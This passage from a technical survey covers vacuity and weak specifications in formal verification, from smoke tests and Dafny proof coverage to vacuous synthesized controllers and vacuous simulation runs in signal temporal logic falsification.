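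They ran the check on part of ESC/Java2 itself, which had 217 classes and 1,890 methods. The run took almost nine hours, about a third of which was spent on the check. It found five contradictions in the contracts of the standard Java library. The ESC/Java2 project's handwritten tests for this kind of mistake had missed all five.

The check also found code that ESC/Java2 had skipped for other reasons. By default, the tool considers only a limited number of passes through a loop. If a loop always needs more, the tool never reaches the code after it, so a division by zero there goes unreported. This happened four times. In 12 other cases, Janota and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suspected contradictions among the contracts of several related classes, which are very hard to locate because the warning shows only the unreachable code.

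### Doomed program points

A point can be reachable and still be certain to lead to failure. Hoenicke, Leino and colleagues (2009), in *It's Doomed; We Can Prove It*, call a program point *doomed* if no execution that passes through it ends normally. Every such execution either violates an assertion or runs forever. Here is one of their examples, in C:

```
if (ptr)
  *ptr = 0;
else
  printf("%d", *ptr);
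```

The `else` branch runs only when `ptr` is null, meaning that it points to nothing, and then tries to read the value `ptr` points to. A smoke test at the start of this branch reports nothing, because executions can reach that point. The branch is still doomed, because every execution that enters it crashes on the next line.

To check a point, the tool adds a flag that becomes true when an execution passes through it. It then tries to prove that no execution with the flag set ends normally. An unreachable point is also doomed, because no execution passes through it, so the check finds everything that a smoke test at that point would find.

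Hoenicke and colleagues wanted a check that would report only definite errors and wouldn't require programmers to write contracts. On 14 small test programs, it found all nine null-pointer errors and raised no false alarms. It can miss errors in larger programs because it approximates loops, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program runs forever. According to the University of Freiburg's *Doomed Program Points* page, the option `/vc:doomed` runs the check in Boogie, a language and verifier that other verification tools use as an intermediate step.

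Smoke tests have become more widely available. Tomb and Joshi list them as a feature of Boogie, Why3 (a platform for program proofs), and Frama-C (which analyzes C programs).

### What a smoke test can miss or misreport

Assumptions can contradict each other even when the solver fails to prove false from them. The solver may run out of time, or the proof may require a kind of reasoning that it does not perform. Suppose a contract assumes that an integer-valued function f, defined on 0, 1, 2 and so on, is never negative and that f(n+1) is always smaller than f(n). These assumptions are contradictory, because an integer cannot keep decreasing forever without becoming negative. But any finite number of cases is consistent, since f can start at a large enough value, so a solver that only tries individual values of n will never find the contradiction.

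The result can also depend on which expressions occur in the program. Solvers often apply an assumption about "all n" only when they encounter an expression of a certain shape, known as a trigger. A smoke test may therefore fail to prove "false" where nothing matches the trigger. If a later assertion contains a matching expression, the solver can find the contradiction there and use it to prove the assertion.

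False alarms occur because programs contain unreachable code for good reasons. A programmer may write a branch for a case that should never arise, much like the defensive property for the arbiter's unused bit pattern. In nine of the cases that Janota and colleagues found, comments showed that the programmer already knew the code was unreachable. ESC/Java2 lets programmers mark such code to silence the warning. Proofs by contradiction also cause false alarms because they start from an intentionally impossible assumption and derive false from it.

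These alarms can make a tool impractical. On one Dafny project, Boogie's smoke test produced 2,897 warnings, too many for Tomb and Joshi to classify. The warnings also referred to the Boogie translation rather than the programmers' original code.

### Reading coverage from the proof

Tomb and Joshi's alternative is to look at which assumptions and lines of code the solver used in the proof. Consider this small method, where "ensures" introduces a postcondition:

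```
requires x > 0
requires x < 100
ensures y > 1
{ y := x + 1; z := 5; }
```

To prove the postcondition, the verifier uses the solver to search for values that satisfy x > 0, x < 100, y = x + 1, z = 5 and the negation of the postcondition, y ≤ 1. There are none, so the postcondition holds. The verifier labels each constraint, and the solver returns the labels of an unsatisfiable core. Here, the core is x > 0, y = x + 1 and y ≤ 1, which are enough for the contradiction.

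The other parts are uncovered. The proof did not use the precondition x < 100, so the programmer could remove it. The proof also did not use the assignment z := 5, so the contract does not constrain z.

Suppose the programmer mistypes the second precondition as x < 0. The solver may then return a core containing only x > 0 and x < 0. The negated postcondition is missing from this core, so the same proof would work for any postcondition. The verifier can then warn that the proof relies on contradictory assumptions.

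However, the original core is still valid, and if the solver returns it, the verifier gives no warning. Minimizing the core would not help, because both cores are already minimal. A smoke test would be more reliable here, because `assert false` can be proved only from the contradiction between the preconditions.

### Dafny's reports

Dafny offers this analysis through two options. `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` reports anything the solver proved without using the goal, and `--warn-redundant-assumptions` reports assumptions that no proof used. Dafny can also write a log that lists the unused parts of each method under the heading "Unused by proof".

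The post demonstrates the last two on a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny proves only that the program never reads outside the list. The method does have a precondition that the list is sorted, but Dafny reports it as redundant because the search stays within the list whatever order the numbers are in. The log also lists both return statements as unused, because the method could return any number and still pass.

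On four projects, Tomb and Joshi found that the analysis raised the average time per solver query by 20% to 73% but changed the median by only −4% to 6%, so a few difficult queries account for most of the increase. The analysis can also make proofs less stable. When they randomly renamed and reordered parts of the queries, which should not affect the results, failures rose from 18 to 85 in one project and from 13 to 42 in another.

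The four projects produced 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned redundant assumptions or assertions, which programmers can usually delete, and 31 came from intentional proofs by contradiction. The most serious mistake was in Dafny itself, where contradictory assumptions about memory built into the verifier caused 69 warnings in one project. Dafny's developers have since corrected this.

On the project with 2,897 smoke-test warnings, the new analysis produced 78 warnings and took less time. This comparison covers one project and one implementation of smoke tests, and fewer warnings are useful only if the analysis does not miss too many real contradictions.

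### Parts that every proof needs

Model checkers can produce similar information about a system that runs indefinitely. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) treats the system as a list of rules that determine its next state. An *inductive validity core* is a subset of these rules that is enough to prove the property. It is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it is enough.

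In one example, a filter combines its input with its previous output using some function f, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The property to prove is that the total never becomes negative. The minimal core leaves out f because an absolute value cannot be negative whatever f does, though the cone of influence would still include f.

Deleting one rule at a time and trying to prove the property again can find a minimal core, but it requires many proofs, some of which may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues instead start from the proof that the model checker has already found. They remove any intermediate facts that the proof does not need, then use the solver to identify which rules the remaining proof used.

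A property can have several minimal cores. Suppose two signals, a and b, both start on, and each has a rule that keeps it on. The property is that at least one of them is always on. Either rule is enough, so there are two minimal cores with one rule each. The coverage score therefore depends on what we count:

| A rule counts as covered if | Covered rules |
|---|---|
| changing that rule alone can make the property fail | 0 of 2 |
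| every minimal core contains it | 0 of 2 |
| the core that the tool happened to find contains it | 1 of 2 |
| at least one minimal core contains it | 2 of 2 |

The row about changing a rule corresponds to mutation coverage. The scores always follow the order shown or tie. If changing a single rule makes the property fail, the other rules alone cannot prove it, so every core must contain that rule. A mutation tool can still give a lower score than the "every core" measure, because it may not try the change that would make the property fail.

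Counting a rule as covered only if every core contains it makes a backup component look unverified, even if the property depends on having either the main component or the backup. Counting it if any core contains it can hide a missing property, because a rule may be covered even though no change to it alone would violate the specification. According to Tomb and Joshi, the 2017 follow-up *Proof-Based Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, by Ghassabani, Gacek, Whalen and others, uses these cores to measure coverage and reported substantial overhead.

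### Code that is covered by a weak specification

Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) tested how well Dafny's dependency information identifies weak specifications in *ProofPulse*. Their tool distinguishes parts that help prove a postcondition from parts that only support other checks, such as whether an index is within a list. For example, a method that calculates a cylinder's volume might require a radius of at least 0. The proof of its postcondition may not need this, because the square of a negative radius is also positive. But the precondition stops callers from passing a negative radius, so the tool marks it for review rather than as unused.

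Silva and colleagues compared the tool's results with human judgments of 252 programs written by language models. The tool matched the human judgments on whether preconditions were necessary in 161 of 167 cases. For postconditions, the researchers report a precision of 90%, meaning that 90% of those the tool classified as strong were also judged strong by people. Most of the postconditions were strong to begin with, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The tool identified 13 of the 34 postconditions that people had judged weak, and it classified no strong ones as weak.

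The tool missed them because a proof can use every line of code and still prove too little. If a sorting method's only postcondition is that each number in the output is no larger than the next, a method that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof uses the method's only line, so coverage is complete even though the method does not sort anything.

### Testing the specification with IronSpec

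The sorting example comes from *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of tools for testing Dafny specifications. *IronSpec* also cites a case from January 2022, when the company Notional Finance found that a verified smart contract already in use allowed someone to spend the same money twice. The proof had passed because part of the contract's specification was vacuous.

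The simplest IronSpec tool checks, without needing a solver, whether the postconditions in a method's contract mention all the method's inputs and outputs. For the sorting method, it gives a high-severity warning because the postcondition never mentions the input list.

IronSpec also includes a method for writing *spec-testing proofs*, which resemble ordinary software tests. The programmer chooses an input and an output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500], because the 1 is missing. Here the proof of rejection fails, but the specification could still be correct, since the solver may be unable to prove a true statement without help. The programmer therefore proves the opposite, which confirms that the specification accepts a wrong answer.

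The third tool makes small changes to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, while the program stays the same. For a postcondition, it works as follows:

1. Discard the change if it makes the specification weaker or leaves its meaning the same, since the proof would pass anyway.
2. Discard it if it makes the specification vacuous.
3. Run the full proof again. If it still passes, show the change to the programmer.

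If a change survives, the program satisfies a requirement that the specification does not impose. The programmer then has to decide whether the specification should include it.

These changes are smaller than the replacements in a vacuity check, so they can reveal other mistakes. One example is the use of "eventually" instead of "next" in the arbiter's property P1, which only the completeness test found. This method would have pointed directly to that mistake, because changing "eventually" to "next" gives a stronger property that the arbiter also satisfies.

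Goldweber and colleagues found ten mistakes in the specifications of six verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them:

| System | Mistakes | What provided the first hint |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a SAT solver | 2 | Check of inputs and outputs |
| Ethereum 2.0 specification | 1 | Check of inputs and outputs |
| Amazon's encryption library for Dafny | 2 | Check of inputs and outputs |
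| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blockchain entries | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
| Distributed Validator, a protocol for Ethereum | 1 | Changes to the specification |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Changes to the specification |

In the encryption library, the contract for the main encryption method allowed it to return a single zero byte whatever the message. The code appeared to be correct, but the proof would not have stopped a later update from breaking it.

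The QBFT mistakes were in the description of the adversary, the dishonest participants that the protocol has to withstand. One rule wrongly prevented the adversary from copying signatures out of certain messages. Mistakes elsewhere let participants use honest participants' signatures without having received them. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction on copying, the proof failed, and they constructed an execution that violated the protocol's main guarantee.

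Across all 14 specifications they tested, including small examples with deliberate mistakes, 61 changes survived. They classified 13 of these as false alarms because the specification was weak on purpose. On the larger systems, testing one part of a specification could take about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers, and writing a full set of spec-testing proofs took up to several days.

In both QBFT and Distributed Validator, all the surviving changes were in the description of the environment rather than the main guarantee, so a reviewer who read only the guarantee would not have found the mistakes.

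## Controllers that satisfy their specification vacuously

The methods described so far check an existing system against a specification. In *reactive synthesis*, a tool builds the system from the specification. The engineer writes the specification in temporal logic and states which signals are inputs from the environment and which are outputs. The tool then constructs a controller that satisfies the specification for every possible sequence of inputs, or reports that none exists. It treats the problem as an infinite game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs at each step, and a correct controller is a winning strategy in this game.

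Vacuity matters more in synthesis than in checking. Someone who designs an arbiter by hand knows its purpose, even if the specification omits part of it, but a synthesis tool has only the formulas. It may return any controller that satisfies them, including one that avoids the intended task. A learned policy can similarly avoid the situation that triggers a requirement. This is especially likely in synthesis if the tool looks for the smallest controller, because ignoring an input saves states.

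Suppose an arbiter serves two devices. Every request must eventually get a grant, and there must never be two grants at once:

G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2) ∧ G ¬(g1 ∧ g2)

The smallest controller for this specification has two states and grants the bus to each device in turn, whether or not any device has requested it. Both response properties are vacuous, since they still hold when the requests are replaced by true.

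Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, explain that tools detect a specification that is too strong, because no controller satisfies it, but return a controller for one that is too weak. Repairing a weak specification by hand is also error-prone. They suggest replacing G(r1 → F g1) with G(r1 ↔ F g1), but no arbiter can satisfy the new formula. If there is no request at step 0, it forbids grants forever, so a request at step 1 can never be granted.

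### Blocking the environment

An arbiter cannot prevent requests, because they are inputs. In many other systems, though, the controller's actions limit what the environment can do, so the controller may be able to make the assumptions false.

Engineers often write assumptions and guarantees in GR(1), whose central formula is

**(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ)**

A GR(1) specification requires that if every assumption a₁ to aₘ holds infinitely often, then every guarantee b₁ to bₙ must hold infinitely often too. Additional rules restrict the moves each side can make. Almagor, Kupferman and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis*, explain that this form is appealing because it has an efficient solution, while synthesis from full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. But as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out, the implication does not restrict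 the system when the environment violates the assumptions.

Consider a bus controller with one assumption and one guarantee. The signal d means that a device has just finished a transfer, and n is a notice from the controller that new data has arrived. The device can finish a transfer only if it had the grant g one step earlier, and the controller may send a notice only in the step after a transfer finishes. The specification is

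G F d → G F n

A sensible controller leaves the grant on and sends a notice after each transfer. But if a controller never turns the grant on, the device never finishes a transfer, so G F d is false and the implication is true. That controller satisfies the specification against every environment without ever sending a notice.

This is antecedent failure, but here the controller causes it. Replacing n with false gives G F d → G F false, which means the transfers eventually stop. The blocking controller satisfies this stronger property, so the guarantee has no effect on the result.

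Existing tools return such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a maze with three columns and two rows, where walls block movement between the rows except in the middle column. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. A moving obstacle shares the maze and is assumed to keep visiting the lower left and upper right cells.

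The robot could do this by waiting for the obstacle to pass and then crossing. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to reach the upper row, moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can never return to that cell, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to visit its own goals. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle column and blocks the only crossing.

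### Requiring interesting witnesses

One remedy is to make non-vacuity part of the synthesis problem. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues proposed this in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) and developed it further in *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021). They require every trace of the controller to satisfy the specification, and at least one trace to violate each strengthened version that the replacement test produces. For P1, this means

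A G(r → F g) ∧ E F G ¬g

The second part requires a trace on which the grants eventually stop, which rules out an arbiter that keeps granting the bus regardless of requests. Replacing g with false would add the condition E F r (a request can occur), but every controller satisfies this because the environment chooses the requests.

LTL cannot express "on some trace", so Bloem and colleagues extended *bounded synthesis*, which fixes the number of states and lets a solver choose the transitions and outputs. To show that no trace violates the specification, the solver also has to assign numbers:

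1. The tool builds an automaton that recognizes violating traces. A trace is a violation if the automaton can pass through certain *accepting* states infinitely often while reading it.
2. It pairs each state of the controller with each state of the automaton, and the solver gives every pair a number.
3. Along any transition between reachable pairs, the number must not fall. When the transition leaves an accepting state, the number must rise.

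A violation would require a loop through an accepting state. The number would have to be higher at the end of the loop than at the start, which is impossible because the loop starts and ends at the same pair. The solver can therefore find suitable numbers only if there is no violation.

To find an interesting witness, the tool uses an automaton that recognizes the desired traces, and the solver marks a path through the pairs. The numbers along this path must decrease at every step until the path reaches an accepting state, after which the next number can be anything. Because the numbers cannot decrease forever, the path keeps returning to accepting states and is therefore a witness. Khalimov and Bloem extend bounded synthesis to all of CTL\* in *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗*.

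The extra constraints do not change the asymptotic complexity, but they can slow the solver considerably. Bloem and colleagues compared both methods on 164 specifications with a one-hour time limit. Ordinary bounded synthesis found controllers for 85 of them. On 44 of these, the non-vacuous version took more than three times as long, including 21 where it took 20 to 1,000 times as long. It timed out on three more.

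### Degrees of vacuity

A non-vacuous controller may still do many things that nobody asked for. For the two-device arbiter, the next controller the tool produced was non-vacuous but kept granting the bus to the second device even if neither device ever requested it. Bloem and colleagues therefore call one controller less vacuous than another if it produces interesting witnesses for every input sequence that the other does, and for at least one more. The tool can repeatedly search for a less vacuous controller until it finds none with the given number of states.

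To test whether this brings controllers closer to what users want, they removed requirements from three complete arbiter specifications. After one to four rounds, the tool produced controllers that satisfied the full original specifications. However, all three were small arbiters for two devices, and the missing requirements mainly ruled out unnecessary grants, which this search tends to remove anyway. The search would have no similar tendency to recover a missing deadline, for example.

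The ordering can also favour strange behaviour. For example, the property (G r) → (F g) requires a grant only if the request stays on forever. An arbiter that waits ten steps before granting is less vacuous than one that waits nine, because it does not grant a request that lasts exactly ten steps. There is always a less vacuous arbiter that waits longer, so the search would favour longer delays.

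Requiring witnesses can also exclude a legitimate controller. The timer-driven traffic lights described earlier satisfy their property vacuously, but they may be what the city wants. If a specification is inherently vacuous, like P1 together with G F g, no controller can satisfy it non-vacuously, so the engineer would first have to remove the redundant property. The method in *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) detects some redundant requirements of this kind while constructing the game.

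One witness per strengthened property is also a weak requirement when the controller can block its environment. Suppose the device on the bus has a request signal. A controller could serve the device forever if the device makes a request at step 0, and otherwise never turn the grant on. This controller is non-vacuous because the traces that begin with a request provide the required witness, but it blocks the device in every other case.

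### Levels of cooperation

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer examine what remains possible after every step. They illustrate the problem with a flight stabilization system that adds small forces to the pilot's commands. The system guarantees low jitter as long as the pilot's commands are well-behaved. But those commands depend on the forces the pilot feels, so the system could satisfy its specification by causing the pilot to give erratic commands.

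Their method ranks controllers by what they achieve. Three possible levels are:

- The controller can ensure that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.
- The controller ensures the guarantees if the assumptions hold, and the environment can always still satisfy the assumptions.
- The controller can ensure neither, but both can still hold if the environment helps.

The possible requirements can be combined into 128 levels, but many are equivalent, leaving 14 distinct levels, excluding the trivial one that every controller satisfies. The method constructs a controller at the highest achievable level, which can move to a higher level during operation if the environment's behaviour allows it. The worst-case time is doubly exponential, as for ordinary LTL synthesis.

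In the bus example, a controller that leaves the grant on meets the middle description in the list. A controller that never turns the grant on satisfies the original implication but makes the assumption impossible to satisfy, so the method ranks it below the first controller.

### Environmentally friendly synthesis

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, adapted GR(1) synthesis to produce robot plans under which the assumptions and guarantees can still hold together at every point. Majumdar and colleagues impose a similar condition, *non-conflictingness*, which requires that the environment still have some way to satisfy its assumptions, whatever has happened so far. This excludes the bus controller that serves the device only after a request at step 0, because if there is no request at that step, the device can never finish a transfer.

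The standard GR(1) algorithm treats a state as winning whether the controller can force progress towards a guarantee or can only keep the environment away from an assumption forever. Majumdar and colleagues add another nested calculation, which accepts a state where the controller can only block an assumption if some path from that state still leads to the guarantee. The tool may first have to add some of the assumptions to the guarantees. This does not change the original implication, since "if A then B" is equivalent to "if A then both A and B".

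The number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states, as in the standard algorithm. The table shows results for larger versions of the maze, including a variant where the obstacle moves faster and can jump over the robot, so the robot cannot block it.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Obstacle can jump | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | No | 34 states, under 1 s, blocks | 1,401 states, 8 s |
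| 3 × 20 | No | 64 states, 21 s, blocks | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | No | 397 states, under 1 s, blocks | 14,259 states, 32 s |
| 3 × 20 | Yes | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 63 × 2 | Yes | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

In the original mazes, the standard algorithm always returned a controller that makes the robot block the obstacle. These controllers were small largely because they avoided the task. When blocking was impossible, the algorithm's controller for the 3 × 20 maze had 3,926 states instead of 64.

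The condition requires only that the environment has some way to satisfy its assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to use it. In the small maze, the obstacle might have to recharge in the lower left before it can go to the upper right. Majumdar and colleagues note that their robot could block this detour and still meet the condition, because a direct route is still open.

Non-conflictingness can also exclude a correct controller. Suppose the bus has an emergency signal, after which the controller must never turn the grant on again. The device can then never finish another transfer, so every correct controller violates non-conflictingness and the tool returns nothing. Cooperative synthesis would still return a controller, but a controller that never turns the grant on would meet the same cooperation level. The non-vacuity requirement works better here because it only requires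 some trace to contain infinitely many transfers. This excludes the controller that never turns the grant on but allows one that stops granting only after an emergency.

### Assumptions that the controller cannot break

Engineers can instead change the specification so that blocking is impossible. A specification is *well-separated* if the controller cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues cite Klein and Pnueli's *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010) among research on writing assumptions that rule out blocking. Maoz and Ringert found that specifications are often not well-separated.

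A simple test is to replace all the guarantees with false and run the synthesis tool again. If the tool finds a controller, that controller makes the assumptions fail, so it would satisfy the original implication whatever the guarantees were. For the bus, the tool would find the controller that never turns the grant on. A thorough test also has to consider later states, because the controller may be able to make the assumptions fail only after some move by the environment.

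The test costs one or more additional runs of the tool, but the engineer then has to repair the assumptions. For the bus, G F d could become

G F(d ∨ ¬g)

This means that if the device keeps the grant from some point on, it continues to finish transfers. If a controller never turns the grant on, the assumption now holds, so the controller has to send notices, which it cannot do without transfers. Leaving the grant on still works, and the ordinary GR(1) algorithm can no longer return a controller that wins by blocking.

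A specification that fails the test can still have good controllers. The original bus specification fails, but a controller that leaves the grant on satisfies it as intended. The repair can also exclude good controllers, such as one that switches the grant on and off at regular intervals so that other devices can use the bus. Under the original assumption, the device still finishes its transfers and the controller sends its notices. The regular gaps in the grant are enough to make the new assumption true, so the controller must send notices even if the device never finishes a transfer, and it fails the specification.

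## Vacuity in simulated signals and falsification

Model checking and synthesis usually work on finite models. In a car or an aircraft, speeds and pressures change continuously, and no algorithm can verify every model of this kind. Engineers therefore simulate these *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical equipment, and check each simulated run against the requirements. A run can pass without testing the requirement, and the usual way of scoring runs can give such a pass an excellent score.

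### Time bounds and robustness

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) extends the temporal logic used so far with basic facts that compare real-valued signals with thresholds, such as speed > 100, and with time bounds on its operators. F[0,5] means "at some point in the next 5 seconds", and G[0,30] means "throughout the next 30 seconds".

Suppose a test bench sends a speed signal to an automatic braking controller, which outputs a brake force between 0 and 100. Whenever the speed exceeds 100, the force must exceed 50 within 5 seconds:

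**G[0,30](speed > 100 → F[0,5] brake > 50)**

Most tools also calculate the *robustness* of a trace, a number that shows how far the trace is from violating the formula. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, credit the idea to Fainekos and Pappas. The rules are simple:

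- The robustness of speed > 100 is speed − 100.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.
- F takes the largest value in its time window, and G takes the smallest.

"If a then b" means "not a, or b". The robustness of the implication is therefore the larger of the "not fast" margin, 100 − speed, and the "brakes" margin, which is the highest value of brake − 50 over the next 5 seconds.

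*Falsification* is a search for inputs that make the robustness negative. An optimizer chooses an input, simulates the system, calculates the robustness and uses the result to choose the next input. An input with negative robustness is a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system satisfies the specification.

The table shows four runs in which the speed and the brake force stay constant:

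| Speed | Brake | "Not fast" margin | "Brakes" margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | −50 | 80 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | −50 | 1 |
| 120 | 60 | −20 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 0 | −20 | −50 | −20 |

The run at speed 20 has the highest score, 80, although the controller had nothing to do. It would score the same with the brake disconnected. The only run in which the controller does its job scores 10.

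Here the score still gives the optimizer some guidance, because raising the speed lowers the score from 80 towards 0. It gives none if the antecedent is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a gear change.

### Vacuity on a trace

Checking a recorded trace for vacuity takes little computation because the tool replaces part of the formula and evaluates the result on the same signals, without a model checker. Under Ball and Kupferman's definition of weak vacuity, a set of tests passes vacuously if every test would still pass after the same replacement. Replacing brake > 50 with false gives G[0,30] speed ≤ 100, so a set of tests passes vacuously if the speed never exceeds 100 in the first 30 seconds of any test.

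Ball and Kupferman also show that tests can cover the whole system and still miss part of the specification. In one example, a circuit must acknowledge each request immediately or within two steps. Three tests use every transition of the circuit, and all pass. But the specification also allows an acknowledgment without a new request, which never happens in the tests. To test this case, a designer would naturally send a single request. The circuit never acknowledges it, because it acknowledges an old request only when another one arrives.

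On a single trace, replacing each part of the formula in turn can report vacuity too often. For example, if we replace the condition speed > 100 with true, the formula requires braking all the time. The run with speed 120 and brake 60 still satisfies it, so the run counts as vacuous, even though it is the kind of test we wanted.

In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos claim that this problem affects every trace that satisfies a formula containing "or", once implications are rewritten as "not a, or b". That is true if the formula evaluates the "or" at only one moment, but it can be false if the "or" is inside an "always". Suppose the speed is 120 and the brake is at 60 for ten seconds, and then the speed drops to 60 and the brake is off. The trace satisfies the braking requirement but neither replacement,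 because each side of the "or" is needed at a different time.

In practice, they look only for antecedent failure. A trace is vacuous if the antecedent is never true during its *effective interval*, the period when its value can affect the result. To find this interval, the tool adds up the bounds of the time operators around the antecedent. For the braking requirement, the interval is 0 to 30 seconds, so a run that first exceeds 100 at 32 seconds is still vacuous. In G[1,2](a → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)), c matters only between 5 and 8 seconds.

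Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos applied this check to runs that S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, had generated for a model of an automatic transmission:

| Requirement | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|
| After a shift from second gear to first, the car does not return to second within 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in first for 2.5 s | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If the engine speed never exceeds 4,500, the car does not exceed 85 in the first 10 s | 97 of 307 |
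| Within 10 s the car reaches 80, and from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500 | 1,996 of 2,000 |

Only six of the 2,000 runs tested whether the car stays in first gear. An engineer who knew only that 2,000 simulations had found no violation would be far too confident in the transmission.

The requirement about reaching 80 has another problem. The English version says "and", but the formula uses an implication:

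F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30] engine ≤ 4500)

A run satisfies this if the car is below 80 at any moment in the first ten seconds. Even the four runs that reached 80 would pass trivially if they started below 80, and the antecedent check would not report them.

### Debugging the formula first

Some mistakes are detectable before anyone runs a simulation. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos check each formula in three stages and return it to the user as soon as one stage finds a problem:

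1. **Validity:** The tool checks whether the formula is a contradiction or a tautology.
2. **Redundancy:** It checks whether any of the requirements joined by "and" follows from the others.
3. **Vacuity:** It rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to basic facts. It then tests for inherent vacuity by replacing each *literal*, meaning a basic fact or its negation, with false, one occurrence at a time. False is always the right replacement because every literal now has positive polarity.

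The tool also has to account for related thresholds on the same signal. In F[0,10](speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] speed > 80), the part about 100 is irrelevant because any speed above 100 is also above 80. A solver that treats the two comparisons as unrelated would miss this. The tool therefore divides the speeds into non-overlapping ranges, here "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100", and rewrites the formula in terms of them.

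To test the method, the researchers used formulas from a study of a graphical specification tool. In that study, 20 people from Arizona State University with little or no experience of requirements and ten people from industry who had worked with them translated English requirements about cars into STL. Of the 87 formulas checked, five failed the validity check, nine were redundant and five were vacuous, so 22% had a detectable problem. The other 68 passed, but they may still not have matched the English.

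One task was to write that at some point in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote:

F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100)

This is a tautology. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. If not, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, including the first 20, so the implication is true at the start. The formula should have "and" instead of the arrow. Someone with a background in formal logic made the same mistake in a separate survey, so inexperience and the graphical tool are not the only causes.

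Another participant answered the same task with F[0,30] speed > 100 ∧ F[0,20] speed > 100. The first part is redundant, and reporting this is useful because it draws attention to a worse mistake. The participant had apparently turned the 20-second duration into a deadline, so a car that exceeded 100 for only an instant would pass.

The checks took between 7 seconds and about two minutes for four of the five faulty formulas that the researchers list. Checking the other took 11 hours because the solver needed a long time to prove that a modified formula was unsatisfiable.

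The transmission formula with the misplaced implication would pass all three stages. Some systems violate it, and each of its literals matters in at least one system. Someone has to compare the formula with the English sentence to find the mistake.

### Reaching the antecedent first

If most simulations never make the antecedent true, a falsifier can search in two phases, as Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications*. The falsifier first looks for an input that makes the antecedent true, then for a continuation that makes the consequent false. For the braking controller, it would raise the speed above 100 and then look for a situation in which the controller brakes too late or too weakly.

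*ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (2017), written for an annual competition between verification tools, gives benchmark results for a Toyota engine model with a controller for the air-fuel mixture. The antecedent is a sudden change in the throttle angle, either from below 8.8° to above 40° or the reverse. From 1 to 5 seconds after such a change, the error in the mixture must stay below 0.008.

The team made 50 attempts with each method and allowed 100 simulations per attempt. The two-phase search used the first half of each simulation to reach the antecedent. The table shows how many attempts found a violation:

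| How the tool chose inputs | Ordinary search | Two-phase search |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The two-phase search succeeded about three times as often with simulated annealing, an optimization method that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck.

In a further experiment, however, the researchers restricted the throttle to a single pulse that always made the antecedent true, and simulated annealing succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts. They conclude that the consequent is the main source of difficulty in this benchmark. The restriction may also have excluded the inputs that disturb the mixture most, such as several pulses in a row.

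The following year's results support this. According to *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report* (2018), by Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, the tool FalStar found a violation in all 50 attempts, after an average of six simulations. FalStar tried the extreme throttle angles, 0° and 61.1°, first, without treating the antecedent separately. Any sudden switch between these angles makes the antecedent true and also stresses the controller.

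### Separating inputs from outputs

Ferrère and colleagues change the score instead of the search. The engineer declares which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and the tool calculates two numbers:

- **Output robustness** shows how much the outputs could change without changing the verdict. The tool treats the inputs as fixed, so a condition on an input scores +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false.
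- **Input vacuity** shows how far the inputs are from testing the system. The outputs could be anything, so every condition on an output scores 0.

For the four runs of the braking controller, this gives:

| Speed | Brake | Ordinary robustness | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | +∞ | 80 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 | +∞ | 1 |
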